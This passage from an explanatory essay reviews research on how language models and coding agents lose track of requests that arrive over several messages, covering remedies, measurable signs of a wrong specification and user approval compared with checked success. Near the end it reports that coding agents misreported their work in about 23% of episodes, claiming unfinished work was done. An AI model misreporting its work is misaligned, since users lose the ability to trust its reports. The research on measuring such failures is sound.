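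So a first draft's influence on the outcome doesn't show that it did harm. It clearly did harm in the bridge game, because the players wanted the cheapest bridge and a cheaper one was available. The social security numbers can't have helped the students either, since they contained no information about wine. But nobody built or used the fitness apps, and nobody asked the story writers what they had hoped to write, so we can't say whether the people in those studies became locked in or made a sensible commitment.

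An experiment could separate the two by varying the first draft and following people until they had used the result. Suppose an experimenter randomly gave 200 similar charities either a fixed or a rotating rota as the first draft, and 80% in each group ended up with the kind they saw first. That would show that the process is not path independent. After two months, the experimenter could show every coordinator how charities with each kind of rota had fared, and offer to convert hers to the other kind at no effort to her. The responses would be informative:

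| What happens after two months | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of rota work equally well, and most coordinators keep theirs | The first draft settled a choice that either option would have served |
| Many coordinators switch | They had not considered the alternative, or the effort of changing had put them off |
| One kind leaves far more shifts unfilled, but coordinators who have it keep it | Lock-in |

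The third result would need checking, because a coordinator might have a good reason to accept more unfilled shifts, such as volunteers who would leave if their days changed. The experimenter would need to count the unfilled shifts and the volunteers who leave, as well as ask the coordinator how satisfied she is, because she may be judging the rota on a scale set by the first draft, like the students pricing wine.

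## How a model's early guesses persist through later feedback

A language model's early guess can also persist after the user corrects it. Suppose the coordinator asks for a rota without saying how many people each shift needs, and the agent guesses that each needs one. Three messages later, she mentions that late shifts need two. The agent changes the part of the program that fills late shifts, but the part that covers holidays still relies on the original guess and looks for a single replacement.

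### One instruction in several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much models lose when a user supplies a task gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into *shards*, which are short messages carrying one piece of information each. One instruction concerns a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to have 60. It becomes five shards:

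1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The models received each instruction in three ways:

- *Full:* the original instruction in one message.
- *Concatenated:* all the shards in one message, as a list.
- *Sharded:* one shard per message, with a reply from the model after each.

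The concatenated version is a control. If splitting and rewording the instruction had lost information, models would fail there too.

In the sharded conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It began with the overall goal and then chose whichever remaining shard best fitted the conversation. The model being tested could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, but it wasn't told that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a right answer or the user ran out of shards, so a lucky early guess counted as a success.

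In the snowball problem, an early answer could lead a model to a wrong final answer. After four messages, 3 hours is a reasonable answer. The fifth message means that 8 snowballs melt every hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. A model that adjusted its earlier answer might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 24 / 20 = 1.2 hours. Its answer of 4.2 hours would use every fact the user gave but ignore the melting during the extra 1.2 hours.

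Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times in each form. That came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
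| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are quality ratings out of 100. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Scores on the concatenated instructions averaged 95% of those on the full instructions, so rewording explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from about 90% to 65%, a relative loss of 28%, but the average loss across their models and tasks was 39%.

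GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost reliability even when the researchers split an instruction into just two messages. Neither model did noticeably worse at translation, though, when given a document two sentences at a time, because new sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones. A rota is more like the snowball problem, since one new rule can change the schedule for every day of the week.

### Aptitude and unreliability

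A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do certain tasks, or that it succeeds only on some attempts. To distinguish these possibilities, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. They defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Suppose a model averages 60% on ten tasks. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

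Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the sharded versions, while unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

The two measures exaggerate the contrast when answers are simply right or wrong. If each task is run ten times, a model could go from solving a task every time to solving it only twice without any change in its aptitude. But the result shows that the models could still complete most of the tasks in conversation, so a second attempt is worthwhile.

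Making the models less random did not solve the problem. *Temperature* controls how much a model's wording varies from run to run. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 when it had the full instruction. In sharded conversations it stayed at around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also at its lowest. Some variation remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

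### Four behaviours that accompany failure

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for explanations and blame four behaviours:

- *Answering too soon.* In maths and code, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth.
- *Building on wrong answers.* Final answers were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier guesses.
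- *Neglecting the middle.* In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each message. After eight messages, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.
- *Writing too much.* On five of the six tasks, models scored 10% to 50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. A long reply tends to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said.

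These comparisons sort finished conversations into groups, so they can't show which behaviour caused the failures. For example, a model might write long replies because a conversation is already going badly.

The simulated user also never objected to wrong answers. When a model answered "3 hours", the user just supplied the next fact. Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem because real users may never supply all the details, whereas the simulated user always did. But a real user who noticed an error would probably push back, which might help the model abandon it.

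### What newer models do

Later models have improved, though unevenly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, and the average loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Chen and colleagues studied rejected suggestions in eight models. On average, the models' performance fell sharply when a task arrived over several messages, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or above on code in every multi-message condition. GPT-5.5's performance also fell relatively little when Tack and colleagues' simulated user revealed just two details late, except in search. So a recent model may handle a few late details well in one kind of task and many late details badly in another.

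*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, tested five families of models with and without reasoning before each reply. It reports that reasoning raised scores by 7 to 14 points overall, with the smallest gains on tests of whether a model avoids acting too soon.

These losses are compatible with the gains in the bug-fixing conversations described earlier, where agents resolved far more tasks after eight turns than after one. Those gains were relative to the first reply to an incomplete request, and the user kept reporting what still failed.

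### Missing information or a misreading

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They accept that models do worse, and found that GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% with full instructions to 48.5% with sharded ones. But they argue that the model can still do the task and fails because it has the wrong idea of what the user wants. They write the chance of a response R, given the conversation so far C, as

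P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The sum runs over every intent I that the user might have. P(I | C) is *inference*, the probability the model assigns to I given the conversation C. P(R | I) is *execution*, the probability that the model produces R if the intent is I.

In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the concatenated instruction and 59.1% with the sharded one on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. If it always understood the concatenated version, and never got the right answer by chance after a misunderstanding, then execution is 0.909 and inference in the sharded conversations is 0.591 / 0.909, or about 0.65. On these assumptions, a rough estimate is that GPT-4o misread about a third of the sharded conversations.

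Liu and colleagues go further and claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Users leave out much of what they mean, so many intents fit the same words.
2. The missing details are not in the conversation, and no model can recover them from it.
3. A model therefore falls back on what an average user would want.
4. A larger model only learns the average user better.

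As evidence, they point out that models of very different sizes in the original study lost a similar share of their scores. They put that loss at about 60%, but it was roughly 40%, because the models kept roughly 60% of their scores.

The argument works for needs that a user never mentions. If nothing in the chat or the charity's records points to the late-shift rule, a larger model can only guess the rule or ask about it. But the argument does not explain failure at the end of a sharded conversation, because by then the user has supplied every shard. Models do well when the same shards are concatenated into one instruction, so the shards must be enough to identify the task.

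The model's own replies can't remove that information either. Let U stand for the user's messages, A for the model's replies and H for the uncertainty about the intent that remains, on average, for an ideal reader. Then

H(I | U, A) ≤ H(I | U)

because an ideal reader can ignore anything unhelpful. If the user's messages settle the intent, they still settle it with the replies in between. An actual model may be unable to ignore its earlier replies, but that is a fault in how it reads the conversation.

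An experiment by Laban and colleagues supports this more directly. They ended some sharded conversations with a message that restated every shard. That message contained everything in the concatenated instruction, but GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5%, compared with 84.4% when it was given the concatenated instruction alone. Missing details can't account for the 18-point difference, so it must come from the earlier conversation, through the model's guesses, the extra length or both.

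Liu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the model in a sharded conversation usually has the raw facts but fails to work out how to apply them. This weaker claim fits the evidence well. For instance, they suggest that a model may take a user's next detail as approval of its previous answer. If the coordinator replies to a draft rota with "late shifts need two people", the agent could treat the rest of the draft as settled, although she may not have looked at it yet.

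### Training a model on its own better answers

If the problem is a misreading, training should be able to reduce it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tested this in *Found in Conversation*, using two-stage training on five models. The models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

In the first stage, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for a specific detail while information is missing, and to answer once it has everything. Most of the good final answers in these examples are the model's own correct answers to instructions joined into one prompt.

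The second stage is *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, much like the training described earlier for conversations with rejected suggestions. Here the frozen copy receives all the shards in one message, while the copy in training receives them one at a time, along with the replies it gave in between. The training compares their predictions only for the final answer. Both copies have the same facts about the task, so the copy in training has to learn to use them when they arrive in pieces.

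These are the percentages of maths problems that the models solved:

| Model | Concatenated, before training | Sharded, before training | Sharded, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

After training, the models reached between 92% and 100% of their original single-message scores. The smallest model's score on concatenated instructions fell from 60.2% to 52.6%, but the others kept most or all of their single-message ability. With a little further training, the method also worked on database queries and calls to software tools.

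None of the models became larger or learned anything about an individual user's habits. This is strong evidence that better training can close the gap, at least when the user eventually says everything that matters.

The training results also suggest that answering too soon causes some of the failures. Learning to wait and ask raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 44.7% to 55.6%. Self-distillation raised it to 71.7%, and most of the improvement therefore came from learning to produce the right final answer when the request arrives in pieces. When the researchers replaced the model's own replies in the middle of the conversation with stock ones, the score reached only 60.0%, so the model evidently needed practice with conversations that contained its own replies.

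Some failures were missing answers rather than wrong guesses that persisted. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave no answer after the last shard in 22% of conversations, which counted as wrong. Training reduced this to 3%. If the model answered those extra conversations as accurately as it answers concatenated instructions, they would account for about half of its improvement.

The simulated user in the main test never said anything false. In a smaller test with 20 problems, the user gave wrong values and corrected them later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5% of these, compared with 71.0% when the user was right from the start, so it could replace a false value when the user said plainly that it was false. It had less practice with users who leave the model to work out which version still applies, like the one who tried out an idea and dropped it.

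### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change its input. The simplest change is to tell it to wait until it has all the facts. In tests by Chen, Wu and Leskovec, this raised Phi-4's score from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. Having GPT-4o-mini decide when the model could answer made all five models they tested worse.

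Other remedies gather up what the user has said. Laban and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested GPT-4o-mini on the same four kinds of task, where it scored about 87% with full instructions, so their results are roughly comparable:

| Remedy | Sharded score | Score with remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the conversation | 53.6 | 54.7 | 3% |
| Store facts in a memory system and retrieve them | 53.6 | 56.5 | 9% |
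| Restate everything so far in every message | 50.4 | 61.8 | 31% |
| Restate everything once, at the end | 50.4 | 66.5 | 44% |
| Rewrite the conversation as one request | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| Start again with a complete list | 50.4 | 84.4 | 93% |

Restating earlier information leaves the model's old answers in the conversation, which probably limits how much restating can help. Repeating everything in each message worked less well than one recap at the end, although the final message was complete in both cases. The recap may have worked better partly because it gave the model an extra turn to answer. Users also can't usually tell in advance which message will be the last, so they may not know when to give the recap.

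Liu and colleagues go further by rewriting the conversation. In their system, a second language model called a *mediator* reads the whole conversation and writes a single request, and the assistant answers only that request. The mediator follows rules that another model worked out by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message requests, using five examples for each kind of task. Under one set of rules, the mediator collects the details the user gave and ignores the assistant's replies. The gain was similar for newer models; GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%.

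The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives little evidence that the system adapts to individuals. They present the rules as a way to learn how a particular user expresses things, but collecting the user's statements and dropping the assistant's guesses would help with almost any user. The simulated users were also much alike.

Laban and colleagues recommend that users start again by asking the model to consolidate everything they have told it and pasting the result into a new chat. The concatenated score of 84.4% in the table assumes a complete and accurate list. The mediator's 73.9% may be a better guide to performance when a model writes the list. The coordinator would need to check the list for the agent's own guesses, such as one person per shift, and for ideas she had dropped.

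Discarding the model's replies isn't always best, however. *Hy-MultiTurn* found that in one kind of conversation, keeping only the user's messages reduced the errors the model introduced itself. In another, the model's earlier replies helped it keep track of requirements that were easy to overlook. If the coordinator and the agent have agreed on a sensible way to handle holidays, but the details are only in the agent's reply, keeping only her messages would lose them.

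Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, keep the conversation but label each of the user's messages by its estimated relevance to the goal. They blame the loss on models giving every turn equal weight. The method improved scores in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%. But it also gives the model the whole labelled history at the end, much like a recap, so putting the messages together may have helped more than labelling them. In the paper's worked example, the user wants to know what percentage of a dance class chose hip-hop. The method marks the question and a necessary fact as "uncertain", but marks the class size, which doesn't affect the answer, as "confirmed".

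A model can also learn to keep a short running memory instead of rereading a growing conversation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one to do this in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*. It did better than models that had the full history, even when it had the full history too. The memory system in the table helped far less, perhaps because it stored facts for a model that had not learned how to use them.

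### When the model also has to search

Conversation can cause a different problem when a model looks up documents before answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions into shards and tested ten models with seven search methods in 1.5 million simulated conversations. One question was who wrote the novel behind a Stanley Kubrick film that a certain album sampled. A user who starts with "I'm trying to find out who the author of a novel is" gives the search method almost nothing to look for.

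Answers to sharded questions scored 11.7% lower on average when each search used all of the user's messages so far, and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest. As in the original study, unreliability rose much more than aptitude fell.

The causes were different, though. Handa and Azad measured the effect of rewording the question (full minus concatenated) separately from the effect of spreading it over several messages (concatenated minus sharded). They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points and spreading the question out raised them by 0.6. A conversation gives the system several chances to search, which can make up for a badly worded query. So in this setting, the average gap between full and sharded questions is not evidence that early guesses persist.

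Even when models retrieved all the necessary passages for both the full and the sharded version of a question, they scored 11.6 points lower on the sharded one. Handa and Azad conclude that models often fail to combine evidence that arrives in different turns.

The value of a recap also depended on the search method. When each search used only the latest message, a final recap recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for the three methods that first pick out names or keywords from the query, but 7% to 39% for the four that search with the user's wording more directly. A recap written for the model may be a poor search query, so an agent that looks things up may need to write a separate query.

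### Follow-up requests with tools

Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, tested nine agents on longer exchanges. Each of the 2,620 conversations starts with an incomplete request, such as a question about when "a big game" is. The agent has to find out which sport and team the user means, then use online tools to answer. The simulated user then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation.

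The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 69.6% of individual requests but all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. Every agent did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request. The Claude Opus 4.8 agent's success rate fell from 74.7% on the first request to 65.4% on the first follow-up, then rose to 68.6% on the second. The largest drop for any agent between the first request and the second follow-up was 16.2 points.

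The follow-ups were new requests and may have been harder, so the decline isn't clear evidence that models got lost again. The benchmark has no single-message version of them for comparison. The language model that judged success was also given only the tool results from the current request, so it could mark an answer as unsupported when an agent had correctly reused something it looked up earlier. Gholami and colleagues say they don't know how much this contributed to the decline. One agent also often gave its answer as ordinary text instead of using the required command, which left the request open and accounts for part of its decline.

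Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.8% of the conversations. If each request had succeeded independently 69.6% of the time, it would have completed 0.696³, or about 34%, so its successes were more concentrated than expected by chance. This could mean that some problems were easier throughout, or that when the agent understood the first request correctly, it tended to get the later ones right too.

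## Measurable signs that the wrong thing is being specified

When an agent keeps falling back on its first guess, the coordinator has to correct it more than once, and those corrections are visible in the chat. She could count them during the work, long before anybody knows whether the rota serves the charity. To interpret the counts, she would need to know how common corrections are in ordinary work and which mistakes don't show up in the chat.

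### How often developers object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, collected from January to September 2026. Developers installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to *commits*, the changes they saved in the project. A language model searched the logs for *pushback*, messages in which a user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that the work failed.

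In sessions with the agent Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts. Including the times users interrupted the agent mid-task raises the figure to 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

These figures are rougher than they look. On 100 prompts labelled by people, the classifier correctly judged whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time. If it is equally likely to mislabel pushback and ordinary prompts, the true pushback rate is about 43%. Its instructions also define a correction as any message in which the user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes the requirements. The coordinator's message would get the same label whether it mentioned the late-shift rule, complained that the agent had ignored the rule, or added a Sunday shift. The pushback rate therefore measures how much steering an agent needs, but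 not whether it brings the result closer to a fixed target.

Baumann and colleagues also classified each session by how the user behaved. The user mainly changed the goal in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common pattern was to keep the same goal and correct the details. This suggests that most pushback occurs while the goal is stable, which is when feedback has the best chance of working. But each session had only one label, so a developer who changed one requirement while making many corrections would probably not be counted as changing the goal.

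Discarded code is another possible sign of a wrong specification. Only 59.4% of the lines agents wrote reached a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 of these deletions and found that in 92 the code did not reappear in any form, so developers had rarely just moved it. But some of the deleted code may have been a deliberate experiment, and the code developers kept was not necessarily right. Where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. The agents in the first group may have written code closer to what developers wanted, or the developers may have reviewed it less carefully.

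The dataset also omits some failures, because a developer who abandons an agent's work entirely may never commit the log. In the first release, from April 2026, 44.3% of lines survived. The later release has more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so better agents may explain only part of the rise in survival.

### What goes wrong when developers object

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions to find out what developers objected to. The sessions came from part of SWE-chat and from logs of the tool that supplied the chats for *Programming by Chat*, so the three studies overlap. A language model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or resisted something the agent had done. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

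The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of episodes and misread the developer's intent in 26.95%. The researchers traced 44.10% of the misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, to underspecified requests. In one case, a developer asked for pagination (separate pages), and the agent built a single page that kept loading as the reader scrolled. The breakdown by cause is less reliable than the other figures because the model that assigned causes agreed with human experts on only 72% of a sample.

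Only 9.33% of episodes had a solution visible in the log. The problem may also have been solved in some of the other 90.67%, since a developer may have fixed the code by hand or moved on without confirming that the repair worked. Of the visible solutions, 91.49% followed pushback and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself. These figures are a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study included an episode only if a developer had objected, which leaves out any misreading the agent fixed before the developer noticed.

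Breakdowns also tended to recur. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same project also had a breakdown 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. A misunderstanding that carries over between sessions would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult project or a demanding developer.

The two studies report very different rates. Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 episodes per user message in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues classified almost half of all prompts as pushback. One episode can contain several objections, and Tang and colleagues discarded nearly half of the episodes they first extracted because the evidence did not support them. A team using such a rate should therefore compare it with its own earlier figures, calculated the same way, not with a published one.

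### Eight indicators

The table lists eight signs that a user or a development team could measure. A *held-back case* is a situation with a known right answer that the user keeps out of the conversation and uses only for checking.

| Indicator | Formula | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated correction | Corrections of an item the user had already corrected ÷ all corrections | A guess that survives feedback, or a word that user and agent understand differently | Faults the user never mentions |
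| Reversals | Changes that undo an earlier change ÷ all changes | Conflicting needs, or a preference that is still forming | A stable choice that is wrong |
| New requirements per round | Number of requirements that first appear in round *t* | A request that left a lot out | Whether each one is a discovery, a new need or an unnecessary addition |
| Late discoveries | Original needs that first come up in the second half of the rounds ÷ all original needs found | Early questions on the wrong topics | Needs that nobody has found yet |
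| Discarded work | 1 − (amount kept ÷ amount produced) | Effort spent on things the user did not want | Wrong work that the user kept |
| Disagreement | Pairs of independent solutions that differ in a way that matters ÷ all pairs | Gaps that different attempts fill differently | Gaps that every attempt fills with the same wrong guess |
| Restatement errors | Wrong or missing items in the agent's summary of the goal ÷ items on the user's own list | A misunderstanding of what the user said | Needs missing from the user's list |
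| Held-back failures | Held-back cases that the result fails ÷ all held-back cases | A result that fits only what came up in the chat | Situations that none of the cases cover |

Suppose the coordinator has made ten corrections, and four of them are about Saturdays, which she had already corrected. Her rate of repeated correction is 40%. She and the agent may mean different things by "fair". If so, another correction in the same words will probably fail too, and she would do better to show the agent a Saturday rota she considers fair.

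The first five indicators depend on what the user says or does, so low values can be misleading. The number of new requirements per round, which unlike volatility ignores deletions and modifications, will fall to zero if the specification is complete or if the agent has stopped asking useful questions. A high value in the first two rounds may be a good sign, because discovering the late-shift rule then takes less rework than discovering it after the charity has published the rota.

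Disagreement can reveal a gap that the user has not noticed. In the simplified charity with four volunteers, a random rota follows the late-shift rule about 18% of the time. If five agents each drew up a rota at random, there would be about a 62% chance that some rotas followed the rule and others broke it:

1 − 0.178⁵ − 0.822⁵ ≈ 0.62

Somebody would still have to notice this difference among the harmless ones, such as who works on Tuesday. Another agent could list the differences between the rotas and ask the coordinator which ones matter. But real agents do not choose at random. Five copies of one model may all tend to give the same person consecutive shifts, in which case all five rotas would break the rule and the disagreement would be zero.

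A summary of the goal, like the ones Tack and colleagues collected from GPT-5.1, is a narrower test. A mistake in the summary is useful to know about, but even a perfect summary of the coordinator's messages would not contain the late-shift rule.

The coordinator could test the result itself by keeping ten past weeks out of the chat and checking whether the program produces a workable rota for each. A program that fails in one week out of five has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten. Weeks from the charity's records are better than ones she invents, because she will leave out whatever she tends to forget. Once she tells the agent about a failure, she needs to replace that week with one the agent hasn't seen.

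The indicators are most informative when they conflict. Suppose the coordinator's corrections fall from six to three to none over three rounds, but the program fails on three of the ten held-back weeks in every round. Her corrections alone would suggest convergence, but the held-back weeks show that the changes she asked for did not fix the remaining faults.

### Estimating the omissions that reviewers missed

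*Capture-recapture* estimates how many faults nobody has found. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many animals in a second catch carry marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that researchers introduced it to software inspection in 1992.

Suppose the charity's treasurer and a long-serving volunteer separately read the requirements file and list what is missing. The treasurer finds 12 omissions and the volunteer finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The volunteer has found half of the treasurer's omissions, so a reasonable guess is that she finds half of all omissions. Her 10 would then be half of 20. In general,

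N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found, m is the number they both found and N is the estimated total. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different omissions, so about 4 remain. A variant for small numbers, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) attributes to Chapman, gives a total of 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

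The method assumes that the set of omissions stays the same during the review, that each reviewer is equally likely to find any of them, and that the reviewers work independently. Tacit needs violate the second assumption. Suppose there are 20 omissions, of which 10 are obvious and 10 are subtle, and each reviewer finds an obvious one with a probability of 90% and a subtle one with a probability of 20%. On average:

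- Each reviewer finds 9 + 2 = 11.
- They have 8.1 + 0.4 = 8.5 in common.
- The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14.2.
- They have found 13.5 between them, so the estimate leaves fewer than one to find.

In fact 6.5 remain. The reviewers agree mostly because they both see the obvious omissions, and the formula mistakes this agreement for thoroughness.

A need that neither reviewer can see does not affect the estimate. The charity could have eight more needs that both reviewers take for granted, and the late-shift rule could easily be one of them. The reviewers' lists would still contain 12 and 10 omissions with 6 in common, so the formula would still give 20 when the true total was 28.

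*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with a known number of defects, between 15 and 29 each. The estimates, based on inspections by software professionals at NASA, tended to be too low. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In an earlier analysis of the same inspections, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, that version's typical error was more than 27% with three inspectors and between 5% and 16% with four or more. Briand and colleagues advise against using any version with fewer than four inspectors.

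The charity's two reviewers fall short of that, so the coordinator should treat the four remaining omissions as a warning that the file is incomplete, not as a count. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that unmet assumptions made estimates too low. They proposed a correction based on past experience, which a charity buying its first scheduler does not have.

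The choice of reviewers matters as much as their number. Two copies of one language model will probably overlook the same things, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If one reviewer looks only at safety and the other only at fairness, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Someone who has run rotas at another charity would be a useful third reviewer because they may not take the same rules for granted.

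### What it means when the user stops objecting

All of these signs can disappear while the result is still wrong, as happens in false convergence. The coordinator may write "looks good" because the rota fits her needs. She may also write it because she is tired of explaining, like some of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed, because she barely looked at the rota, or because the agent convinced her that a faulty rota is sound.

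How much her silence tells us depends on how often she would stay silent about a wrong rota. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of rotas are right at this stage and that she accepts 95% of the right ones without comment. If she also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted rota is right is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.83

If she accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 64%. If she accepts 95% of those too, the chance is 60%, the same as before she looked, so her approval carries no information.

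Experiments give some reason to worry that people check answers too little. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a language model's answers without any indication of uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Showing how uncertain the model was about each answer as a whole helped, but participants still reported searching the internet for only 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% of the right ones.

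Agents' own reports can also make users less watchful. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of episodes, typically by claiming that something was finished or working when it was not. This figure includes only cases the developer discovered, since a developer who believed a false claim would have had no reason to object.

A shorter conversation doesn't necessarily mean the result is closer to what the user meant. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5 than in sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, but their satisfaction was about 8% lower. The researchers think that users often gave up earlier.

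Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures pass without complaint. They used language models to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the models classified 62,557 as having failed in some way. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. In one common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the *silent mismatch*, the answer served a different goal from the user's but was plausible enough that the user didn't object. In another, the *confidence trap*, the user accepted a wrong answer that the model had stated with complete confidence.

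The 79% overstates how often users let a failure pass. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the log could hardly contain a complaint about the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no complaint. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that was almost inevitable in single-message conversations. Models identified the failures from transcripts, which may not show what the user needed, so they could miss a mismatch or report one that wasn't there.

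A user can estimate what share of errors she catches by having someone plant mistakes for her to find, a method Harlan Mills proposed for testing programs in the 1970s. Suppose the coordinator asks a colleague to put five mistakes into the next rota without saying where, and she finds three of them along with six real ones. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, she catches about 60% of both, so there were about ten real mistakes and four remain. The 60% is also an estimate of *d*, the share of visible errors she notices in the toy model of a feedback loop. Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones, so her true rate is probably lower. Her colleague also can't plant a breach of a rule that neither of them has thought of.

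### User approval compared with checked success

Several recent studies compare what people approve of with what an agent achieved. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used customer-service tasks in which a program can check whether the agent made the right changes, for example to an order or a flight. A language model played the customer. Three people who didn't know the outcomes then rated 150 of the conversations from 1 to 7.

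They rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, meaning 5 or higher, and the agent had failed in 23 of those. The published percentages imply the following comparison:

| Readers' rating | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfactory | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |

The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing from the readers' satisfaction about whether the agent had succeeded. With only 40 satisfactory conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. But across all 150 conversations, satisfaction and success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.147), which makes a strong positive relationship unlikely. The high failure rate reflects how the researchers chose the sample, so it doesn't describe customer service in general.

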